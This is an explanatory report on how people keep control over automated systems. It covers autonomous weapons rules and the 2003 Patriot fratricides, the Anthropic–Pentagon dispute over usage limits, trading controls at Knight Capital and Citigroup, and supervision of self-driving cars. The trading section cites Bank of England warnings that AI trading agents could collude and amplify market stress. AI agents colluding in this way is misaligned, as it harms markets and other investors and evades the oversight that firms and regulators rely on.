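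Engineers have approached the same problem through design. In *Meaningful human control* (2022), Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derive properties that a development team can check. One is an explicit statement of the circumstances in which the system may morally operate. Another is that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system, which would rule out blaming an operator who had no time to act. Simeon Calvert, a transport engineer at Delft, has worked on assessing the two conditions in automated driving, where the tracing condition depends on how involved the driver is and how well the driver understands the vehicle and the responsibility that comes with it.

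These proposals make progress by replacing one vague question with several narrower ones that testers can answer by measurement, such as how much time an operator has and what the screen shows. Someone still has to set the risk tolerance by deciding how many seconds are enough.

### Who decides what under the American rules

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it avoids the word "control". American officials interpret the requirement broadly, to mean that people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon but need not steer it by hand.

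Several groups therefore share authority. Years before any attack, designers and testers determine what the weapon can recognise and how it responds to something new. The directive requires realistic testing against opponents who adapt, an interface that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon must also finish its engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must stop or refer the decision to the operator.

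Senior officials then decide whether the risk is acceptable. Most new autonomous weapons need approval twice, before formal development and before fielding, from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking military officer. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review if the military need is urgent. These officials see test results and legal advice but do not know exactly where the weapon will be used.

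A commander can make an imperfect weapon much safer by limiting the kinds of target, the area and the duration of the attack. A munition that can mistake a bus for a troop carrier is less dangerous if it searches for ten minutes over open sea than if it searches all day along a motorway. These limits are the cap in the delegation models, and the commander sets them with local knowledge that the designer and the reviewer did not have. The operator comes last and may be able to abort an attack if the weapon stays in contact and there is time.

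The directive was still in force in mid-2026, and its central phrase still had no clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law and make the phrase more concrete. Systems would have to allow human supervision, intervention or termination, and manual control if something fails. They would also have to record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses, and could not use autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

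A statute would matter because the Pentagon can rewrite a directive on its own authority. But the bill relies on the Pentagon's testing office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, and the Arms Control Association notes that this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Senior review also depends on somebody first classifying a weapon as autonomous, and Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreement on what the term means.

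### The Patriot losses of 2003

An operator's power to stop an attack is the last safeguard in this chain. Patriot, an American air-defence system, shows how little protection this power can give. Its radar and computer detect and classify objects in the air, and its launchers fire interceptors at them. In one mode the crew has to start each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless the crew stops it.

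On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria covered missiles from around the world and were much broader than the Iraqi threat required. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably lost power. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had only a limited link to other units and a poor view of the wider air traffic. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire at what seemed to be heading straight for them, and the army had trained them to react fast and trust the system.

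Ten days later a Patriot battery killed an American pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre recounts that after the first accident crews kept their launchers on standby so that the system couldn't fire by itself. On 2 April, a battery's screen showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, and once the launchers were ready it fired two interceptors, which hit a Navy F/A-18. The crew's ability to prevent the launch had depended on keeping the launchers on standby, and they changed that setting without realising what would follow.

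The number of friendly aircraft made such errors likely. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If one sortie in 10,000 had produced a track that the computer misclassified as a missile, there would have been about four false alarms against nine real missiles, so roughly three alarms in ten would have been false. At one in 2,000, there would have been about 20 false alarms, and most alarms would have come from friendly aircraft. A crew who knew this would have had good reason to hesitate, but a crew who had practised mainly against simulated missiles would have learned to trust the computer when it identified a missile. The batteries are known to have shot down eleven targets, two of which were friendly.

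Neither of the two Delft conditions was met. Everyone in the coalition had an overwhelming reason not to shoot down its own aircraft, but the battery could not respond to that reason because the aircraft's transponder was silent and the system's definition of a missile was broad. The people at the controls did not understand the weaknesses of the classification well enough, although others did. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the crews had formal authority, but the computer had most of the real authority.

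There is still a case for Patriot's automation, because a real missile leaves a crew little time and hesitating could kill everyone at the base. The Tornado crew might have survived if the battery had held its fire a little longer, but always waiting would eventually let a missile through. The Defense Science Board recommended involving operators more and changing the software, displays and training to make that possible.

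Directive 3000.09 still exempts some supervised systems from senior review if they defend a base or vessel against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption is understandable, since these systems have a narrow purpose and militaries have used them for decades. But it covers weapons like Patriot, which give operators the least time to intervene and the weakest veto.

### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular arms, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. Many of them wanted the November 2026 review conference to authorize negotiations on a binding protocol.

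Seven countries from different regions had asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, then proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. Fewer supported a binding treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but that figure includes states that were only open to negotiating one, according to the legal news service Jurist.

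The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker result. An expert group will work on an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, but states will decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the drafting is over. Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, and diplomats spent hours of the last night on a handful of words, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The Swiss chair called the deal a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country in favour of new laws found it disappointing, though better than it might have been.

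Supporters of a binding treaty argue that states wrote the existing laws of war for people who judge each attack, without automated targeting in mind. They also fear that the technology will spread before diplomats agree, since armies already use it in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. They think voluntary rules would fail as soon as one side saw an advantage in ignoring them. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a special role in upholding the laws of war, wants binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For the rest, it wants limits on targets, duration, area and supervision, similar to those a careful commander would set.

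The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Jurist reports that the American delegation preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considers existing humanitarian law sufficient. Russia has also argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. American officials have said over the years that autonomy can reduce civilian deaths by making attacks more accurate, so a broad ban might prevent weapons that would save lives. A prohibition is also hard to draft without an agreed definition. A definition that covers any weapon able to select and attack a target by itself might include the naval guns that protect ships, while developers could easily design weapons that fall outside a narrow one.

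Existing law settles a good deal. For example, a commander who launches an indiscriminate attack breaks it, whatever the weapon. But it does not specify how long a munition may search for targets, or how much time and information an operator needs for a veto to count as supervision. The Patriot crews had too little of both. A treaty or a voluntary code could set rules on either point. The case for binding limits is strongest where both sides in a war would gain from restraint but neither will exercise it alone.

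A treaty would bind only the states that joined. Some observers and former military officials want governments to consider negotiating outside the present framework, so that Russia or the United States could not block the text. States banned anti-personnel mines this way in 1997. Neither country joined, but the ban still changed what many other armies buy and use. The absence of the largest producers could matter more for autonomous weapons, because a state whose opponent had them would have a reason to stay out too.

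### Anthropic, the Pentagon and the supplier's limits

The American directive and the Geneva proposals both assume that governments set the limits. In 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, raised the question of whether a supplier may also set some.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's terms of use allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to replace the restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the bans on those two uses, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary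 Judgment* (2026).

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree. It refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. He made the designation formal on 3 March.

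Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the company had based its proposed limits on its understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted different terms.

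The Pentagon saw the dispute as being about who commands. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations and said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Unlike a software company, the government answers to voters and courts for how it fights. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argues on practical grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of an essential system leaves the military uncertain whether it can rely on that system.

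How much control Anthropic wanted was in dispute. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, stated that the company's leaders had said in a December 2025 meeting that the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If so, the arrangement would have been unworkable in an emergency, since a Patriot crew with a minute to decide would not have time to call the company. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage terms, and noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to that operation.

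She also found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the terms, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or alter or shut down a model after delivery. In practice, its limits were promises by the user. That weakens the claim that the company held a veto, though a military lawyer would still have to treat the terms as binding.

Much of the difficulty is that the company that trained the model knows most about how it fails, while the commander knows the target and answers for the deaths. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires someone who understands the system well enough and also bears responsibility for its use, and either side could try to provide that person. Under "all lawful uses", the Pentagon would have to learn the model's weaknesses through its own pre-deployment tests and would decide in its own review whether Claude was fit for a weapon.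 Under Anthropic's terms, the supplier's doubts would be enough to rule out the use. The Pentagon's approach leaves the decision with publicly accountable people, but "lawful" is a loose limit on autonomous weapons while Congress has no statute on them and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. Anthropic's approach adds a second check by people with technical knowledge, but they are unelected, and another supplier might set its limits for worse reasons.

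The courts have mostly ruled on a different question, whether the government could penalise the company for refusing. On 27 August Judge Lin held that it could not. She found that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The designation rested on a law that covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and the Pentagon had conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

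The Pentagon had also used a 2018 law, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review decisions made under it. On 25 September that court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. As Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains, the 2018 law covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Although Anthropic could not reach into a deployed model, it shaped each new version's behaviour through training, and the military could not use an old version indefinitely. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because of its views.

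Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same designation. If she is right about the effect, companies that know of a weakness in their models will be less willing to write it into a contract, and the Pentagon will have to find more of those weaknesses itself.

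Both rulings stand for now because they concern different laws. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely. The Pentagon has not waited for the outcome. By September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

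## Automated trading: limits, alerts and the power to stop

A Patriot crew had about a minute to veto the computer, but a share-trading program can react to a new price in millionths of a second. The American broker Knight Capital once made about 4 million unintended trades in 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second. A clerk who took one second to approve each trade would have needed 46 days without a break. People can therefore control such trading only by setting limits beforehand and keeping the power to stop everything.

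Trading counts as algorithmic under EU law if a computer determines any detail of an order other than where to send it, even if a trader approves the order afterwards, according to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator. The risk comes from the price, size or timing the program chose, and the trader who approves the order may know little about any of them.

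### Five layers of control

The details vary between firms, but authority is usually divided as follows.

| Layer | What it does | Who sets it | Who may change or use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss limit for the firm | Caps what the whole firm may lose | The board | The board |
| Desk limits | Cap the position or loss of each group of traders | The risk department, within the board's total | The risk department, at a desk's request |
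| Pre-trade checks | Reject orders by price, size or message rate | Trading, risk and compliance staff together | The same staff, after a review, but no trader alone |
| Kill switch | Cancels all orders that have not yet traded | The firm | Designated staff, and the exchange in some circumstances |
| Exchange halts | Stop trading in one share or a whole market | The exchange, under its regulator's rules | The exchange |

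The board's limit expresses the firm's risk tolerance. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the EU's technical standard for these firms, requires them to base their market and credit limits on their capital, risk tolerance and experience, among other things. A firm whose board accepts a loss of 50 million dollars in a day might let each of ten desks lose up to 4 million and keep the remaining 10 million in reserve.

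Pre-trade checks run inside the firm's own computers, so they are as fast as the trading. For a share that trades at 50 dollars, a price collar of 5 per cent rejects any buy order above 52.50. Other checks cap the value of an order, the number of shares in it and the number of messages a program may send. The EU standard also requires a throttle that counts how often a strategy has run and disables it after a preset number of runs, until a designated employee turns it back on. The strategy therefore stays off by default, unlike Patriot's automatic mode, which fires unless an operator intervenes.

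A kill switch cannot undo completed trades, so a firm that uses it late still has to sell whatever it bought. Exchanges have a similar power over their members. EU rules, as reproduced by the legal publisher Better Regulation, let an exchange suspend a member on its own initiative or at the request of the member or the authorities.

Halts affect everyone, including firms that did nothing wrong. American exchanges pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, usually pause again at 13 per cent, and close for the day at 20 per cent. European exchanges mostly halt shares one at a time.

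### Why the broker keeps the controls

Many investors trade through a broker's connection to the exchange, and the fastest would prefer as few checks as possible. The American Market Access Rule, or Rule 15c3-5, makes the broker responsible for checking their orders as well as its own. The broker's controls must prevent orders that are erroneous or exceed preset credit and capital limits. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), also requires the controls to stay under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

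The EU standard follows the same principle. A firm that gives clients direct access to an exchange must be the only one able to set or change the limits on their orders. A firm that buys its trading software remains fully responsible for it. A person designated by senior management must authorise each new trading program. While the program runs, the trader in charge and an independent risk team must both monitor it, and alerts must arrive within five seconds of a problem. Britain kept this standard after leaving the EU.

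These rules prevent the people who profit from a loose limit from loosening it themselves. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a set of findings from the body that oversees American brokers, criticises firms that still let an exchange or trading platform set their financial thresholds without their involvement.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American shares. Its order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure to Power Peg, an old function in the router that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when a customer's order was complete, and did not test the function again. In July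 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch that turned on Power Peg, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work.

At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts and people generally did not read them. When trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders for 212 customer requests after it had filled them.

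At the market opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not linked that limit to any control that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The technology team searched for the fault while the router went on trading. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

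Within about 45 minutes, Knight had unintentionally bought some 3.5 billion dollars of shares and sold short another 3.15 billion. It lost over 460 million dollars on these positions. Its trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10 per cent while Knight made more than half of all trades.

At the morning's average pace, the unwanted position would have passed $2 million in about a second. An automatic block at that level would have stopped the router almost immediately. An alert that took five seconds would have arrived after about 7,400 trades, and if a person had then taken a minute to react, another 89,000 would have gone through.

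Knight also had no rule on when to disconnect a faulty system, so staff had to decide during the crisis. Suppose a needless shutdown would have cost 1 million dollars in lost business, a fault was losing 10 million dollars a minute, and one more minute of investigation would have shown whether the trades were wrong. If the probability of a fault is p, waiting costs 10p million dollars on average and stopping at once costs 1 − p million. Stopping is better whenever p is above about 9 per cent, and the staff had seen enough to put the probability far higher. A firm can do this calculation in advance and instruct the person on duty to disconnect first and investigate afterwards.

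The Market Access Rule was already in force, and Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate under it in March. By mistake, the certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The internal reviews had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so the signature identified the chief executive as responsible, but he lacked the understanding that the tracing condition also requires. Knight agreed to pay 12 million dollars in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

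### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Knight had a limit, but no block enforced it. Citigroup's London office had blocks, but they were too loose, and its most important check only produced a warning.

A trader working in Britain on a public holiday wanted to sell $58 million of European shares, but typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for dollars. Each unit cost about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion. A data feed was down, so the field the trader checked used −1 in place of the missing price and showed −58 million, which looked right. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes how each control then performed.

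| Control | Could the trader dismiss it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks at 2 billion dollars or 200 million shares per order | No | Cancelled 58 of 349 orders, worth 248 billion dollars |
| Warnings at lower values, including 100 million dollars for the whole basket | Yes | The trader dismissed them all |
| Final confirmation showing about 196 billion dollars | Yes | The trader clicked "OK" |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | No | Suspended 242 orders, worth 163 billion dollars |
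| Alerts to monitoring staff | No, they went to other teams | Nobody warned the trader |

The warnings appeared at 08:56 in a single window with 711 lines, 18 of which were visible without scrolling. Only 65 of the lines reported hard blocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks. The trader could override all the others with one click, without reading them.

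The team that normally watched these orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 08:48. That desk received 284 alerts about very large orders and did not act on them. When share prices fell, its staff called trading desks and read the newswires to find out why. A separate risk team, whose software had filtered out most of the alerts, sent an email at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trading had stopped.

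The trader found the error from a risk screen, which at 09:07 showed that the desk had sold far more than it owned. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the orders at 09:10:30. By then Citigroup had sold 1.4 billion dollars of shares, an index of European shares outside Britain had briefly fallen just over 4 per cent, and the firm had lost 48 million dollars. The loss could easily have been much larger. The trading program was spreading the sales over the whole day to avoid moving the price, so in 14 minutes it had sold less than 1 per cent of what it had received. The two British regulators fined the firm a total of 61.6 million pounds.

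Citigroup's New York desk had introduced a hard block on the total value of a basket in 2013, and the limit stood at 4 billion dollars. London had only the warning at 100 million dollars, which could not display the total because the data feed was down. The New York limit was 69 times what the London trader meant to sell, but it would still have stopped the whole order. It would also have left the trader free to make almost any decision the firm could want, like the cap in the delegation models. Citigroup added the same block in London eleven days later.

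### What a hard block costs

Even if blocks work much better than warnings, replacing every warning with a block would also stop legitimate trades, and the person who sent them may have no time to fix the problem. In May 2018 a Citigroup client wanted to move 3.5 million shares from another bank. Citigroup was to buy and sell the same number at the day's closing price, so the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both because they exceeded its limit of 20 million euros per order. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase and split it in two. One part, for 2 million shares, reached the closing auction with no matching sale and pushed up the price. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost 2.7 million dollars on a trade that should have carried almost no risk.

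If blocking a legitimate order costs $5,000 in delay and extra work, a block that prevents one $48 million error is worth having even if it also stops 9,000 good orders. If the typical error it prevents costs $20,000, the block loses money once it stops more than four good orders for each bad one. This favors loose hard limits against disasters and warnings for smaller mistakes. ESMA recommends a similar arrangement, with warnings that start at lower thresholds and require active input to dismiss, such as re-entering the order's details. Retyping might not have saved the Citigroup trader, who could have put the same number in the same wrong box. Typing the order's total value in dollars would have been a better test.

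A firm also needs a way to release a legitimate order that its controls have blocked. The EU standard allows this for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, if the risk department verifies the order and a designated person authorises it. A hard block therefore escalates the decision to people. ESMA adds that traders must not get round a block by cutting an order into smaller pieces. When an order is split, firms must also check the running total of the pieces against the original order, a check that Knight's router lacked.

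Pressure to loosen a limit is strongest in turbulent markets, when it blocks more legitimate orders. One of Citigroup's automatic controls suspended trading in a share after its price had moved 5 per cent. In March 2020, as the pandemic shook markets, a desk raised the threshold to 15 per cent, and nobody reviewed it for two years. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders. FINRA has found American firms that raise limits during the day without approval or fail to restore them afterwards. The obvious remedy is to give every temporary increase an expiry time, so that keeping the looser limit requires a new decision.

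Recent inspections suggest that most firms now have the checks but that responsibility for them is less clear. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All had adequate pre-trade controls, but some had not properly defined who was responsible for them, and some compliance staff understood them poorly. The FCA required formal attestations from two of the firms, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). ESMA's 2026 guidance, which followed an EU-wide inspection prompted by the 2022 crash in Nordic share prices, reports similarly uneven governance.

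### AI traders and the whole market

A block on order size works the same way whether a person, a simple program or an AI model chose the order, but AI makes testing harder. ESMA warns that small adjustments to a model can add up to a major, untested change in its behaviour, and recommends that firms consider testing again after retraining. The EU's AI Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk, so the main safeguards remain the general rules on algorithms.

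It is uncertain how soon firms will hand whole trading decisions to AI agents. Some traders expect the danger of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to keep people in the job for a while (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). The Bank of England is already testing whether AI agents might herd (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). Jonathan Hall, a member of its financial policy committee, has warned that they could also collude, amplify price swings and make it harder to find buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

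Each firm's own limits offer little protection against herding. If a hundred firms each sell $1 billion of the same shares, none breaches a $4 billion limit, but the market has to absorb $100 billion. Only an exchange or a regulator can act on the total. Seers (2026) reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that keeping a human in the loop for every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic". According to Computer Weekly, the Bank is exploring kill switches that could halt trading if AI models go wrong.

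Like Knight's router, such a switch would need an owner and a rule for when to use it. It would also be more dangerous to use than a single firm's switch. Other firms can usually take the place of one that disconnects, but stopping many AI traders at once would remove buyers along with sellers and could deepen a fall in prices. The EU standard already requires each firm to be able to shut down its programs without causing disorder in the market, but testing a simultaneous shutdown would require many competing firms to take part.

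## Self-driving cars: where they may drive and who steps in

A self-driving car that stops is still in the road, perhaps in a motorway lane or in front of an ambulance, whereas a trading firm can leave the market by disconnecting a faulty program. The car's designers therefore have to decide what it does when it cannot continue, who takes over and how quickly.

### The operational design domain

A self-driving system may drive only under stated conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. These conditions usually include the type of road, the area, the speed and the weather. A robotaxi's domain might be the streets of one city, at up to 50 miles an hour, in any weather except snow.

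The manufacturer defines the domain, because it knows what it has tested, and a public authority usually approves it. In California that authority is the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Until 2026 the DMV could punish a company only by suspending or revoking its permit, which it rarely did, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). When Cruise robotaxis blocked emergency crews in 2023, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet. New rules from April 2026 let the DMV restrict a domain by area, road type or weather, and reduce a company's fleet or its operating hours.

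UNECE, the UN commission that hosts talks on vehicle standards, sets limits for every manufacturer of cars that drive themselves on motorways in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). The self-driving system may operate only at speeds up to 130 km/h, on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions. The manufacturer may declare a lower top speed, and the system must slow down when its sensors' range is too short. Within those limits, the driver decides when to switch it on.

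A car may reach the end of its domain at a predictable point, such as a motorway exit, or without notice, when it meets roadworks or heavy rain. If there is a driver, the car signals the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally means slowing to a stop, on the hard shoulder if it can get there. A driverless car has to do this without human help.

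Pulling over can itself cause harm. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise lost its permit after officials accused it of misrepresenting the crash, and it never carried passengers without a driver again.

### Who has to take over

SAE International, an engineering association, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. Three of the levels differ in who must act when the system reaches its limits.

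| Level | The person's job | Time to act | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: the system assists a driver | Watch the road constantly and correct the car | Often a second or two, without warning | The car may crash |
| 3: the system drives, with a driver on call | Take over when the car asks | Normally at least ten seconds under Regulation 157 | The car stops |
| 4: the system drives alone within its domain | Answer the car's questions from a distance | No fixed limit | The car waits or pulls over |

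At levels 0 and 1 a person does most of the driving. Nobody sells a level 5 car, which would have no limits on its domain.

### A driver who watches constantly

A level 2 system steers and controls the speed, but "the responsibility remains with the driver" (UNECE, 2024). The driver has to do the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge thought people could not sustain, and research on the road supports her. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed volunteers for a month as they got used to a Volvo with a level 2 system. By the end, the drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

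More warning time does not help a driver who isn't looking. By the time American regulators closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024, they had found 59 crashes in which the hazard was visible for at least five seconds beforehand, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. Supervision can therefore fail even when there is plenty of time to react, though these figures don't measure how often it fails, because they leave out every driver who looked up and braked.

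The best-known failure happened under a professional's supervision. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to watch the car and take over if necessary, was at the wheel and alone in the car.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and it discarded the record of her earlier movement each time, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians outside marked crossings. With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second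 pause at this point to stop the car from braking for false alarms, and had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was about four metres from her.

Vasquez had been looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her distraction as the probable cause but also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing little about their complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one.

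Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Many people saw this outcome as an example of what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already called a "moral crumple zone". When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had little control over how the system behaved, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's main examples were the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

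The Tempe case fits the idea only in part. Vasquez had a brake pedal and several seconds to use it, and she neglected the one task that Uber paid her to do, so some of the blame was hers. But other people had chosen the one-second pause, disabled the emergency brakes and removed the second operator. With each choice they accepted more risk, assuming that the person at the wheel would catch whatever the software missed. That person spent hours driving around the same streets with almost nothing to do, so her inattention was foreseeable, and Uber could have guarded against it. When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car and monitored their attention.

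### A driver who gets ten seconds' notice

At level 3 the driver may stop watching, and the system must manage every situation, including its own failures, until the driver is back in control. Under Regulation 157, any built-in screen that the driver is using for something else must switch off as soon as the system asks the driver to take over. If the driver ignores the request, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins its minimum risk manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has a severe fault. At 130 km/h the car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds.

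Most people can put their hands on the wheel in that time. A 2019 review of 129 experiments found that drivers took control after an average of about 2.7 seconds. But in a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers asked to take over at motorway speed with no emergency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Those drivers had no reason to hurry, so the slowest times probably overstate the problem. But they knew they were in an experiment and would soon have to act, unlike a commuter who has been watching a film for an hour.

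Drivers can also take hold of the wheel more easily than they can work out what the traffic around them is doing. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed up to 40 seconds to regain steady control, and a car at 130 km/h travels about 1.4 kilometres in that time. Ten seconds is therefore enough for most drivers to take the wheel but too short for some of them to drive well.

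Regulation 157 requires the car to be able to stop by itself if the driver is slow to respond. This is much better than the arrangement in Tempe, where the car relied on the driver to stop it in time. Danger remains when a driver responds quickly but badly, and when the car has stopped in a motorway lane.

### A car that asks for advice

Robotaxis have nobody at the wheel, but people still help them through remote assistance, in which staff give the car information or advice while the software keeps driving. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has about 70 of these staff on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. This works only if the cars rarely need help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that seven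 companies refused to tell the office how often their staff step in, so outsiders cannot check the workload.

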